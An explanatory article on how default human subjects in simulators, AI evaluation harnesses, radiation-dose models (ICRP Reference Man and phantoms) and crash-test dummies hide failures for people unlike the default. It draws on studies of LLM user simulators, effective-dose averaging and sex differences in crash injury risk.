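# Default human subjects in simulators and test harnesses, and what they hide from AI evaluation

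## What a default subject is and how it enters a test

Engineers who test a machine that deals with people often replace the people with stand-ins. A stand-in may be a mannequin fitted with sensors, a set of equations for how a body absorbs insulin, an animated pedestrian or a language model playing a customer. It costs less than a volunteer, it can repeat a trial thousands of times, and nobody gets hurt. Someone still has to decide how tall, quick, patient or ill the stand-in is. The *default subject* is the person a simulator or test uses when nobody specifies another.

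A test can find only the failures that its subject would reveal. Two well-documented cases come from outside AI. Radiation protection long relied on a single Reference Man, and crash testing long relied on a dummy built like an average man. Five more cases concern AI: the pedestrians and the model drivers in tests of automated cars, the virtual patients used to train insulin controllers, the simulated bodies used to train assistive robots, and the language models that play customers for AI agents and patients for medical chatbots.

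### Simulators, learning systems and test harnesses

A simulator is a program that approximates part of the world so that engineers can try things out in it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators as approximating both how the world changes after each action and what the robot's sensors would pick up. A simulated person is mostly part of the first approximation, because the program computes how the person moves in response to the robot. Human behaviour is hard to model, so simulators typically give these people only preset movements and a few basic reactions.

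Many systems also learn inside the simulator. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the goal as maximising the total of a numerical reward. Engineers call the resulting rule for choosing actions the *policy*. The policy maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ × Rₜ, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is one kind of *objective*, a quantity that training is meant to increase or decrease.

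A *test harness* is the set of tasks, simulated people and scoring rules used to run an evaluation. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides an evaluation into tasks with fixed success criteria, repeated attempts at each task, and graders that score the attempts. Tests of conversational systems often need a second language model to play the user.

Developers often train and test a system on the same simulated people. The system then learns to suit one kind of person and is tested on that same kind.

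### Defaults on paper and defaults nobody chose

A *reference subject* is a default subject that a standard defines with stated measurements or behaviour. Critics can look up its height or reaction time and argue for a different value. Other defaults arise when someone leaves a field blank. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) contains several versions of the instructions for a model that plays a user. The fullest version has slots for the user's goal, demographics and writing style, while the shortest has only the goal. A model given the shortest version must still write like some kind of person, so it falls back on a default that nobody chose.

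For *The Personality Trap* (2026), Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues gave five language models answers to a personality questionnaire, with no demographic details, and had each model invent people to match. GPT-4o made 99% of its people white, and GPT-3.5 made 89% white. Gender varied widely between models. GPT-3.5 produced 91% women, while GPT-4o produced 45% men, 26% women and almost all the rest non-binary. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current simulators, but they show that changing the model can change the default subject even when the prompt stays the same.

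Human designers imagine an unspecified user more predictably. Sim, Radka and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Default Persona During Design*, asked people in the United States to picture the user of a technology. The sample was 213 members of an online panel, 34 students in a professional master's programme that normally requires software experience, and 182 online participants who had worked as software developers, engineers or product managers. Each participant pictured the user of one of four products: a health-tracking watch, a home security system, a social media platform or augmented-reality glasses. They gave the user a first name and answered eight open questions about that person's day, schooling and character. They were not told that the study was about gender. Two coders identified the user's gender from the pronouns and a closing question, and agreed every time.

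Men made up 69% of the users imagined by the panel sample, 76.5% of those imagined by the students and 75.8% of those imagined by the online professionals. Interest in the products does not explain this imbalance. In a preliminary survey of 130 people, women were about half of those who wanted the security system, yet only 12.5% of the professionals who imagined its user thought of a woman. For social media, however, the panel sample imagined women 56% of the time, and the professionals did so 43% of the time, which did not differ significantly from women's share of the population.

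The professionals' overall figure mostly reflects men's answers, because 144 of the 182 were men. Women in that sample pictured a woman half the time, and men did so 17.5% of the time. With the two sexes weighted equally, the professionals pictured a woman about 34% of the time, compared with 29% for the panel sample weighted the same way, so there is no sign here that professional experience strengthens the default.

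The study also does not show whether imagined users affect a finished simulator. Participants described one imaginary person in an online survey but built nothing, and Sim and colleagues did not trace any product decision back to an imagined user. A team that pictures a man may still use measurements of both sexes in its simulator, and another team may copy a published reference subject without picturing anyone. The imagined users were also mostly white, college-educated and under forty, but the researchers treated those findings as exploratory.

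### Dynamics, objective and pass mark

A default can enter a test at three places, and a hypothetical pedestrian crossing can illustrate all of them. The crossing is 12 metres wide, and its signal learns how long to stay green.

The *dynamics* are the rules for how the simulated person responds. Suppose every simulated pedestrian walks at 1.2 metres a second and crosses a 12-metre road in 10 seconds. A signal controller trained on these pedestrians may give them 11 seconds of green. Someone who walks at half that speed would have covered only 6.6 metres when the light changes, but no run fails because the simulator includes no one that slow.

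The *objective* defines what counts as good for the person. Suppose the reward drops by one point for every second a pedestrian waits at the kerb, but doesn't drop when the pedestrian has to hurry. That suits people who can easily walk fast. Someone with a painful hip would gladly wait longer for a longer green, but further training only makes the signal better at shortening waits, even when people then have to hurry. Adding slow walkers to the simulator would not fix this, since the reward would still depend only on how long they wait.

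The *pass mark* is the threshold against which the tester judges a result. For example, a run might pass if the pedestrian is within a metre of the far kerb when the light changes. At 1.2 metres a second, the last metre takes 0.8 seconds, and at half that speed it takes 1.7. Even if the simulator models everyone's speed correctly and the reward is fair, a signal that leaves some people in the road will still pass.

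Real pass criteria can assume a default subject. For a customer-support conversation, one criterion Anthropic offers is that it finish in under ten turns. That limit is sensible for a customer who states the problem clearly, but may be too strict for one writing in a second language. Knowing about the user can also change the score. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that evaluators who knew the user's circumstances identified risks that uninformed evaluators missed, especially for highly vulnerable users.

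When a language model does the grading, its leanings affect the grades. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 models rate texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness and compared the ratings with those of human groups. Without demographic details in the prompt, the models agreed best with White and college-educated raters, and equally well with men and women. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average difference between agreement with White raters and agreement with Black raters was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to shifting just under a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. This gap is modest, but telling the models to judge as a member of a given group did not close it. That instruction tended to move their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups.

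### The arithmetic of a hidden gap

How much a default hides depends on how many people differ from it and how much worse the system does with them. If group g makes up share p_g of real users, and the system succeeds with that group at rate s_g, then

true performance = Σ p_g × s_g,

with the sum running over all groups. A test with one default subject reports only that subject's rate.

In a hypothetical example, the default group makes up 70% of users, and the system succeeds with them 90% of the time and with everyone else 60% of the time. Its true success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, or 81%, but the measured rate is 90% because the test includes only the default group. The difference looks worse in the failure rates, which are 10% in the test, 19% in use, and 40% among the people the test left out.

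The nine missing points are the share of users outside the default (0.3) times the difference in success rates (also 0.3). If the system works equally well for everybody, even an unusual default leaves the reported figure accurate. The error is also small when few users fall outside the default. With 5% outside, the test would be off by only 1.5 points, although the system would still fail those users 40% of the time. A perfectly representative test can also hide this problem if the tester publishes only the overall 81%. A *disaggregated result*, which gives a separate score for each group, would show the 60%.

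### Narrow populations and unrealistic stand-ins

The sum above holds only if the test measures the default group correctly. A test population can leave out whole kinds of people, but a stand-in can also behave unlike anyone, including the people it is supposed to represent. If a simulated customer is so cooperative that the system succeeds 95% of the time, the report overstates even the default group's true success rate of 90%. Adding equally cooperative customers of other ages and backgrounds would widen the population without correcting this error.

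*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measures the two faults separately. The researchers took real conversations with chatbots, extracted what each user wanted, and had simulators pursue the same goals. They then sorted all the conversations into 500 clusters by how fully users specified their requests, how they reacted to answers, and how they wrote. Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. The quantity Σ P(c) × log(P(c)/Q(c)) grows when common human behaviours are scarce among the simulated users, which the researchers call *low recall*. With P and Q swapped, it grows when simulated users do things real users rarely do, which they call *low precision*. Both quantities are zero when P and Q are identical.

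Across 24 simulators, the two faults occurred together. Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the closest to real users on coding tasks, scored 0.26 on both measures, while real users compared with other real users who had similar goals scored 0.025. On writing tasks, Gemini scored 0.48 and 0.47. Most simulators also behaved much like one another, so replacing one with another will seldom bring in the missing people, though Mehri and colleagues got closer to real users by combining simulators with complementary habits. Their measures cover only behaviour, but simulated users can also change a test's result. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators and found that the simulated users created an "easy mode" that inflated success rates.

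### The sim-to-real gap and domain randomisation

Roboticists met this problem earlier, when simulating friction, motors and cameras. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and how it performs with real people or in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the performance gap and write it as |J_sim − J_real|, where J is a given policy's expected total reward in each setting. They distinguish it from the reality gap, the mismatch between the two settings themselves. A simulator can be wrong about people in ways that don't affect the task, and a robust policy will then perform as well in the real world as in simulation. An unrealistic stand-in is therefore a reason to measure performance with real people, but it does not establish that performance will drop. The danger is greatest when the policy has learned to exploit the error, for instance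 by relying on a simulated human who always steps aside.

*Domain randomisation* is a common remedy. Engineers vary the simulator's parameters during training, such as mass, friction, lighting or delay, so that the system does not depend on one setting and the range is more likely to include real conditions. For the crossing, that would mean drawing each pedestrian's speed at random, say between 0.4 and 1.6 metres a second. The method has a strong record. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a 2017 detector that learned only from synthetic images with random textures and lighting, and that located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Later work widened the ranges automatically and got a robot hand to manipulate a physical Rubik's Cube. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that use software tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text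 and faulty motors with failed software calls.

Randomisation has not always been enough. He and Xu report that for one four-legged robot, a policy trained with random dynamics alone did not transfer to the hardware, and the engineers had to build a better model of the motors first and randomise only what remained uncertain. More randomisation did least to narrow the gap between simulation and reality for cloth and other soft objects. Robustness can also reduce performance, because a policy that must cope with every condition may become cautious. For example, a crossing signal that cannot sense who is on the road would have to hold up traffic every time for the slowest pedestrian it must allow for.

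Randomisation varies simulated people only along the parameters that the simulator already has. If the program has no rule for turning back, random walking speeds will never produce a pedestrian who stops halfway across and goes back for a dropped glove. Random speeds would also not change the reward, which is based only on waiting, or the pass mark, which is set one metre short of the kerb.

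## Reference Man in radiation protection

Radiation scientists agreed on a default subject in 1949 and have revised him ever since. They needed one because a radiation dose depends on the body that receives it. The basic quantity, *absorbed dose*, is the energy that radiation leaves in a tissue divided by the tissue's mass, measured in grays (joules per kilogram). A badge on a worker's chest can record the radiation arriving at that spot, but physicists can't measure the dose inside the worker's liver, so they calculate it from a model of the body.

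For a source outside the body, the model must specify how deep each organ lies and how much tissue shields it. For inhaled radioactive dust, it must also specify how much air the person breathes, where the dust goes and how long it stays. Organ size also matters, because if two thyroid glands absorb the same energy and one has half the mass, it receives twice the dose. Regulators make many of these calculations in advance, for instance to decide how much of a substance a plant may release, when there is no actual person to measure.

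### From Standard Man to Reference Man

*The reference individual of radiation protection* (1995), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, traces the use of a 70-kilogram "standard man" in physiological models back to at least the 1920s. Health physicists from the United States, Britain and Canada adopted this model at a conference in Chalk River in 1949 so they could compare their estimates of doses from radioactive material inside the body. They specified masses for 25 organs and tissues, amounts of 15 chemical elements and a daily water intake.

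The later revisions came from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations many governments use when writing their rules. In 1963 it set up a task group to revise Standard Man, which it renamed Reference Man. The group's main job was to describe a typical worker, but ICRP also asked it to note differences due to age, sex and habits, especially for fetuses, infants and children. ICRP published the *Report of the Task Group on Reference Man*, usually known as Publication 23, in 1975.

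Reference Man is between 20 and 30 years old, weighs 70 kilograms and is 170 centimetres tall. He is Caucasian and lives as a Western European or North American would. *Introducing Reference Girl* (2021), a page by the American anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, quotes this definition. *Reference man*, a page from the University of Groningen's radiation-protection academy, gives the same height and weight and adds that he lives in a moderate climate. The task group that defined Reference Man also gathered data on women and children, but the data were mostly anatomical and yielded only a few reference values.

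A young man was a defensible choice for a group whose first task was to describe a worker. He became a poorer choice as regulators paid more attention to the public, which includes babies and pensioners. ICRP gave this shift and the amount of new data on how radioactive substances behave in the body as its two reasons for starting a revision in 1984.

### Both sexes, six ages, one part of the world

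ICRP did not finish the revision until Publication 89 (2002), which replaced the single man with male and female reference individuals at six ages: newborn, 1, 5, 10 and 15 years, and adult. The adult man is now 176 centimetres tall and weighs 73 kilograms, and the adult woman is 163 centimetres and 60 kilograms. Separate chapters cover the fetus and the changes during pregnancy.

The new reference individuals were still based on Western Europeans and North Americans. ICRP took their heights from surveys in 19 European countries in the 1970s and 1980s, using the figures for 18-year-olds as the adult heights. To get the adult weights, it added 10% to the weight of European 18-year-olds for the man and of European 16-year-old girls for the woman. ICRP chose these populations because researchers had studied them well, and because it needed one complete body whose organs add up to the right total.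 It thought it neither feasible nor necessary for a reference individual to represent a well-defined population.

Asian governments found ICRP's Reference Man awkward to use in the decisions they faced after the Chernobyl accident. Those decisions were a large part of the reason the International Atomic Energy Agency brought together data from countries in Asia and the Pacific in its *Compilation of anatomical, physiological and metabolic characteristics for a Reference Asian Man* (1998). With every country counted equally, men averaged 166 centimetres and 58 kilograms, and women 155 centimetres and 50 kilograms. ICRP's adult man is about 15 kilograms heavier than the average man in the survey. But a single Asian reference had the same problem on a smaller scale, because average male height ranged from 163 centimetres in some countries to 171 in Pakistan. The participants settled on the middle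 of each range as a compromise and advised countries to use their own figures for detailed work.

The European default distorted doses from radiation outside the body very little, because normal variation in size and build hardly changes the result, according to the IAEA. Organ masses reported from China and Japan were also close to the reference values, even though people there were smaller. Differences between populations matter more when radioactive material enters the body. A Chinese man has only about half the reference man's body fat, which can considerably change the dose from certain substances. The way the body handles iodine varies widely with the amount in the diet, and radioactive iodine is one of the main hazards after a reactor accident. Many attempts to build a national reference person focused on body size, which ICRP considered generally less important than such differences.

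### From tables to phantoms

Physicists use a *phantom*, a three-dimensional model of the body, to represent where the organs are, which a table of organ masses does not show. A program sends simulated particles through it and adds up the energy they leave in each organ. Scientists at Oak Ridge built an early phantom from mathematical shapes, using information gathered for Reference Man.

ICRP's *Adult Reference Computational Phantoms* (2009), or Publication 110, introduced anatomically realistic models of a man and a woman. Their makers started from Golem and Laura, existing models of two real people whose height and weight were close to the reference values, and adjusted the organs to the masses in Publication 89. The female model therefore has its own anatomy rather than being a scaled-down version of the male one.

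Both phantoms consist of small boxes, or voxels, which are too large to represent some thin tissues. The man's voxels measure about 2 by 2 by 8 millimetres, while the sensitive layer of the skin is 0.05 millimetres thick. *New mesh-type phantoms and their dosimetric applications, including emergencies* (Kim, Yeom and colleagues, 2018) describes how an ICRP task group converted both phantoms into meshes of millions of triangles or tetrahedra. The meshes include the thin layers, and users can bend or resize the phantoms to match a worker's posture and build, which is very difficult with voxels.

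Kim and colleagues also checked how much the new anatomy changed the doses. For X-rays and gamma rays, apart from the lowest energies, it changed the effective dose, the official whole-body figure, by less than 2% when the source was outside the body and less than 5% when it was inside. For low-energy electrons arriving from outside, which barely penetrate the skin, the old and new values differed by a factor of up to 7,000. When ICRP published the adult mesh phantoms in 2020, it concluded that its existing values for effective dose remained valid. The coarser bodies had therefore done little harm for most exposures, with one big exception involving a tissue that the voxels could not represent at all.

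To show that the meshes could change shape, ICRP also made smaller and larger adult versions, at the 10th and 90th percentiles of height and weight. These help estimate doses to workers after accidents with industrial radiography sources. The percentiles are for what ICRP calls the Caucasian population, the same group on which the reference body was based.

ICRP added children later, publishing ten voxel phantoms in 2020, a boy and a girl at each of the five younger ages. ICRP (2025) announced the mesh versions, Publication 156, in March 2025. ICRP's report on pregnant women, *Pregnant-female Mesh-type Reference Computational Phantoms*, is still a draft.

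### How effective dose averages two bodies

Regulators usually compare *effective dose* with a limit. Its calculation combines the doses to the separate male and female phantoms, so men and women do not get separate official doses. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) sets out the current version of the calculation.

The calculation starts with the absorbed dose to each organ, in grays. Some kinds of radiation do more biological damage than others for the same energy, so physicists multiply by a radiation weight, which is 1 for X-rays and 20 for alpha particles. The result is the organ's *equivalent dose*, in sieverts:

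H_T = Σ w_R × D_T,R,

where D_T,R is the absorbed dose to organ T from radiation of type R, and w_R is the weight for that type.

They do this once for the male phantom and once for the female. As ICRPaedia's *Reference Person*, an entry in ICRP's online encyclopaedia, explains, they average the two results organ by organ before going any further. Only then do they multiply each average by a tissue weight, w_T, and add up the organs:

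E = Σ w_T × (H_T,male + H_T,female) / 2.

The tissue weights reflect how much each organ contributes to the total harm from radiation, mainly cancer, and add up to 1. GreenFacts' *Tissue weighting factors* lists the 2007 values as 0.12 each for the lung, breast, stomach, colon and red bone marrow, 0.04 each for the thyroid and liver, and 0.01 each for the brain and skin.

In a hypothetical exposure, the male phantom's lungs receive 8 millisieverts and the female phantom's lungs receive 12. The average is 10, and multiplying it by the lungs' tissue weighting factor of 0.12 gives a contribution of 1.2 millisieverts to effective dose. The contribution would also be 1.2 if both phantoms had received 10, or if the male had received 2 and the female 18, so someone who sees only the effective dose can't tell these cases apart. Separate calculations for the first case would give 0.96 millisieverts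 for the male phantom and 1.44 for the female.

The weights contain a second average. According to ICRPaedia's *Effective dose*, they are rounded values averaged over age and sex. Nearly all breast cancers occur in women, for example, yet the calculation uses a breast weight of 0.12 for everybody. That weight would be considerably higher if it were calculated for women alone, and close to zero for men alone. So even if the two phantoms received the same dose in every organ, effective dose would still leave out any difference between the sexes in how likely that dose is to cause cancer.

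A better phantom corrects only the organ doses. The organ dose calculation corresponds to a simulator's dynamics, the weights applied to those doses are more like its objective, and the dose limit corresponds to its pass mark. ICRP's revisions since 1975 have improved the organ dose calculation most.

### A tool for setting limits

In a consultation text on the foundations of its dose quantities, ICRP acknowledges that sex, age and individual sensitivity influence a person's risk, and explains that the definitions leave them out. ICRP introduced the forerunner of effective dose in 1977, mainly to control the exposure of workers. An employer has to add up a worker's dose from an X-ray machine and from inhaled dust, and compare the sum with a limit. A single number calculated the same way for everyone is very convenient for this.

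Effective dose is therefore unsuitable for estimating a particular person's risk. In its later guidance on dose quantities, ICRP describes it as a value for sex-averaged reference persons of specified ages, most commonly used at doses below 100 millisieverts. To estimate one woman's risk after an accident, a physicist would use the absorbed dose in each of her organs and apply a risk model for her age and sex to each type of cancer. Publication 89 likewise recommends using a known person's own measurements, where they exist, when reconstructing a past exposure.

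This answers the charge that ICRP assumes everyone is average, but it doesn't settle whether a limit on effective dose is low enough for people at above-average risk. A limit can protect them without a separate calculation if whoever sets it takes their risk into account. Setting a separate, stricter limit for women could give employers a reason not to hire them.

### The survivors' data and the case for women and children

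Both sides rely heavily on the long-term study of survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Drawing mainly on these survivors, the US National Research Council's BEIR VII report (2006) estimated that a single dose of 0.1 gray to an American population would cause about 800 extra cases of solid cancer (all cancers except those of the blood) per 100,000 men and 1,300 per 100,000 women. It also estimated about 100 extra cases of leukaemia per 100,000 men and 70 per 100,000 women. The uncertainty is large, with ranges for solid cancer of 400 to 1,600 in men and 690 to 2,500 in women. Without any such exposure, about 45,500 of the men and 36,900 of the women would develop solid cancer.

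Age made a larger difference than sex. For all cancers combined, the same report estimated about 690 extra cases per 100,000 men exposed at age 30 and about 4,800 per 100,000 girls exposed as newborns, or about seven times as many.

Averaging the men's and women's estimates for solid cancer gives 1,050, about a fifth below the women's figure. Averaging over age matters much more for a baby girl, whose estimated risk is over four times the average for both sexes and all ages. Averaging over age is easier to defend for lifelong exposure, which includes everyone's childhood years, than for a single release that reaches a nursery.

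In *The Use of Reference Man in Radiation Protection Standards and Guidance* (2009), the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, an American non-profit, found Reference Man throughout radiation regulations, including those meant to protect the general public. It called the use of this model scientifically inappropriate because most people fall outside the definition, and argued that such rules generally fail to protect those most at risk, who are often women and children. Beyond Nuclear has proposed replacing Reference Man with a "Reference Girl".

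Part of this criticism was already out of date in 2021, when Beyond Nuclear wrote that current standards were based on Reference Man. By then, ICRP had provided reference values for women and children for almost two decades. But national rules can lag far behind ICRP, and IEER was criticizing regulations. The cancer figures also support the critics' central claim that the same dose is riskier for women on average, and much riskier for young children.

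Adding a Reference Girl only as another phantom would give a better estimate of the dose to a girl's organs, which can matter a great deal when a child swallows or inhales something radioactive. But if the calculation still applied the same averaged weights and compared the result with the same limit, it would leave out her greater chance of cancer per unit of dose. The critics are in effect arguing for a lower limit based on the people at greatest risk.

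The survivors' data also depend on a default body. Nobody in Hiroshima wore a dosimeter, so researchers had to calculate the survivors' organ doses. *The reference individual of radiation protection* reports that the resulting risk estimates were based on the Oak Ridge phantom. An error in that phantom could therefore have affected the comparison between men and women. It is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because most of the radiation came from outside the body and penetrated deeply, and body differences matter least for that kind of exposure. The tissue weights are based on cancer risks averaged over an Asian and a Euro-American population, so they do not come only from Western data either.

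### The position in 2026

ICRP now has reference phantoms of men, women, boys and girls, and plans to use its full family of mesh phantoms, including those of pregnant women, to calculate doses for its next general recommendations. Effective dose still averages the male and female results and uses one set of tissue weights.

The main dispute in the United States is now over how far below the legal limits operators must keep exposures. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, proposed new radiation rules. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reported for NPR that they would end a 50-year-old requirement that companies keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limit. The proposal would also let some workers receive higher doses in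 special circumstances. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Brumfiel that ALARA had been a fair idea, but in practice it pushed companies into ever stricter measures and left unclear what counted as reasonable.

Opponents say the regulator is giving up its duty to protect the public. Cindy Folkers argued in *Reframing radiation exposure as a “benefit”* (Beyond Nuclear International, 2026) that the change would let plants release more radioactive pollution and might violate the Atomic Energy Act. Folkers also objected to the executive order behind it, which rejects the model in which even small doses can cause some harm. Whether small doses cause harm is a separate question from whether women and children face more harm than men. If very small doses harmed no one, the difference between the sexes would matter only at higher doses.

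Beyond Nuclear has also continued to argue about sex and age. In September 2026 it promoted Atoms & Eve, a joint educational campaign with the Generational Radiation Impact Project. The campaign's page, Beyond Nuclear's *Radiation harm isn’t gender-neutral. And no one is talking about it* (2026), objects to policy built around an "average" worker and calls for biological sex to become a primary indicator of health risk.

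The nuclear industry wants change in the other direction. On 26 November 2026 the World Nuclear Association, its trade body, called on ICRP and governments to adopt a simpler approach to very low doses, with effort proportionate to the risk. Whether that would leave women and children worse off depends on whose risk the regulator uses to decide what is proportionate. The same is true of ending ALARA, which gives everyone a margin by keeping doses well below the limit. People at above-average risk need that margin most. If operators no longer had to provide it, those people would depend more on the limit itself, which regulators express in a quantity averaged over both sexes.

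## Crash-test dummies and the female body

Crash testing also uses a standard man, a dummy made of steel, foam and vinyl. US regulators first wrote a crash-test dummy into their rules in the 1970s. They use dummies to check whether cars meet safety standards and to award star ratings, so carmakers have good reason to design seat belts and air bags that suit the dummies.

### How a dummy turns a crash into a score

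Sensors inside a dummy record forces, accelerations and chest compression. A dummy can't break a hip or bleed, so engineers need an *injury-risk curve*, which gives the probability of a particular injury at each sensor reading.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, described how it develops these curves in a report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026). Researchers put a dead person's body through an impact, record the injuries, and repeat the impact with a dummy. With enough pairs they can fit a curve, often of the form

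P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where x is the dummy's reading and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the injuries. The regulator then sets a pass mark for that reading. Suppose a chest compression of 40 millimetres means a 30% chance of serious injury. A pass mark of 40 accepts that risk for people whose ribs are like those in the tests, and a higher one for a woman with brittle bones.

The US frontal star rating combines the risks to four parts of the body:

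P = 1 − (1 − p_head)(1 − p_neck)(1 − p_chest)(1 − p_thigh).

Hypothetical risks of 5%, 4%, 10% and 2% give a combined risk of 19.6%. The formula omits feet and ankles, so injuries to them don't lower a car's star rating.

### An average man and a scaled-down woman

US frontal tests still use the Hybrid III family of dummies. The mid-size male dummy is about 175 centimetres tall and weighs 77 kilograms, according to the podcast episode *America needs fat dummies* (2026). The small female dummy is about 150 centimetres tall and weighs 49 kilograms, according to Dealership Guy's *Transportation department debuts more accurate female crash test dummy* (2025). It represents a 5th-percentile woman, so only about one woman in twenty is smaller. Early designers concentrated on the mid-size male dummy, then scaled it down to make the small female and up to make a large male.

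The US federal standard for frontal crashes added a small female dummy in 2003. The side-impact standard added small female dummies in 2010, and the star ratings added them with 2011 models. The frontal rating test puts a male dummy in the driver's seat and a small female dummy in the front passenger seat, while the frontal standard also puts the female dummy in the driver's seat. In the side ratings, a small female dummy sits behind a male dummy in the driver's seat when a barrier hits the car, and sits in the driver's seat when the car slides into a pole. US tests therefore do put female dummies in the driver's seat, contrary to a common complaint, but those dummies always represent a very small woman.

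Scaling changes a body's size but not its shape, so a man's pelvis shrunk by 14% keeps all its angles. According to Dealership Guy, Chris O'Connor, who runs the dummy maker Humanetics, told NPR that a woman's pelvis is more rounded and holds the seat belt differently. This matters because a lap belt that slips over the hip bones presses into the abdomen. *Restrained Male and Female Occupants in Frontal Crashes* examined the angles of the joints between the neck vertebrae in scans of 423 adults, and scaling would leave those angles unchanged too. Lower-leg injury depends on bone strength and on how the foot meets the pedals, and a shortened man's leg may get both wrong. NHTSA is still studying how women's ankles respond when the foot is on the brake rather than the accelerator.

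Even the official specification for the small female dummy did not match the dummies in use. The dummy's chest jacket represents flesh, including breasts, and affects how the belt lies. NHTSA (2025) acknowledged that no jacket had met the specification since the dummy entered the rules in 2000. The two manufacturers' jackets also differed, and studies in the mid-2000s found that the dummies performed differently in the tests. From about 2006, NHTSA tested each car with the same brand the carmaker had used. A corrected specification took effect in February 2025.

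### The THOR-05F

The THOR-05F is a new small female dummy for frontal crashes, whose shape and responses are based on women's bodies where data exist. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) gives its history. NHTSA and Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018. In later rear-seat tests, the ribs bent permanently, instruments broke and data were lost. Engineers redesigned the chest from 2022 to 2024, then ran 570 tests to check that results were consistent across dummies and laboratories. The new chest survived the rear-seat test, and its score for resemblance to a human chest, where lower is better, rose only from 1.4 to 1.5.

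On the same scale, the female Hybrid III's chest scores about 4.3. Averaged over six body regions, the THOR-05F scores 1.21 and the older dummy 2.66. The neck improved from 2.08 to 1.11 and the legs from 2.35 to 1.22, but the chest, which gets less public attention than the pelvis, improved most. Some of the improvement probably comes from newer engineering rather than female anatomy, since NHTSA has also developed a male THOR to improve on the older male dummy. Hutter and colleagues judged the upper chest against tests on six small women's bodies, but still judged the lower chest against scaled results from seven mid-size men.

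The US Department of Transportation released the design for the female crash-test dummy in November 2025. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design...* (2025), says the dummy has over 150 sensors and takes three times as many injury measurements as current dummies. Manufacturers can now build it and carmakers can test with it. Some coverage reported that carmakers would have to use it, including NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies*, which also described the dummy as an average woman.

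As of late 2026, the design is public and researchers use the dummy, but no US rule requires it. NHTSA would have to add it to the official list of dummies, then change the frontal standard or the star ratings to use it. The dummy's injury criteria and seating procedures were still unfinished in early 2026. The male THOR dummy isn't required either, although NHTSA proposed adding it to the list in 2023. Humanetics' *The Turning Point for Inclusive Automotive Safety* reports that NHTSA hopes to finish the rules by 2027 or 2028, though Humanetics has a commercial interest in those rules. A bill in Congress would force NHTSA to act, but it had not advanced since a Senate committee reported it in July 2025, according to a June 2026 copy of Congress Docket's *She DRIVES Act* (2025).

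### Deaths in matched crashes

Women and men drive different cars and have different crashes, so raw death counts are a poor measure of how well a car protects each sex. *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) largely avoids this problem by comparing people in the same car. It uses the federal census of fatal crashes from 1975 to 2019 and selects 255,566 vehicles with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died. Both people had to have the same belt use and air-bag provision.

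The basic calculation compares two ratios. Suppose that in cars with a woman driving and a male passenger, 60 drivers die for every 50 passengers, a ratio of 1.2. In cars with two men, 50 drivers die for every 50 passengers, a ratio of 1. Dividing 1.2 by 1 gives women drivers a 20% higher risk of death than men. Comparing drivers with male passengers in both groups adjusts for how severe the crashes were. Noh and colleagues also used regression models to account for age.

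| Vehicle model years | Women's extra fatality risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2020 | 17.9% | 16.8% to 19.0% |
| 2010–2020 | 6.3% | 0.9% to 11.7% |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% | −6.9% to 12.7% |

The 18% figure is mostly out of date, since about 71% of the vehicles in that data had no air bags. The 2.9% figure is too uncertain to establish that the gap has closed, because it is compatible with anything from a 7% lower risk for women to a 13% higher one. Many people also drive older cars, and in crashes from 2015 to 2019 involving vehicles of all ages, women's extra risk was 9.1%.

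### Injuries that people survive

NHTSA's newer study is less encouraging. Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, used two national samples of police-reported crashes, from 2000 to 2015 and 2017 to 2022. They compared 25 injury outcomes in six types of crash, using 150 statistical models that adjusted for up to 23 other factors, including age, belt use, vehicle type and, except in rollovers, the car's change in speed.

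Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models, and men in none. If the sexes were equally vulnerable, chance would produce about four models with significantly higher odds for women. The models overlap, so this is a rough comparison, but 39 is far too many to attribute to chance.

In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 1.46 times men's, and their odds of a moderate or worse foot or ankle injury were 2.28 times men's. The odds ratio was 1.16 for serious injuries and 0.82 for deaths, but neither was statistically significant. NHTSA announced the first result as a 46% higher "risk", although odds and risk are different quantities. The difference is small here because only about 7% of people in these frontal crashes had a moderate or worse injury. If men's risk were 6%, the odds ratio would put women's at 8.5%, an increase of 42%.

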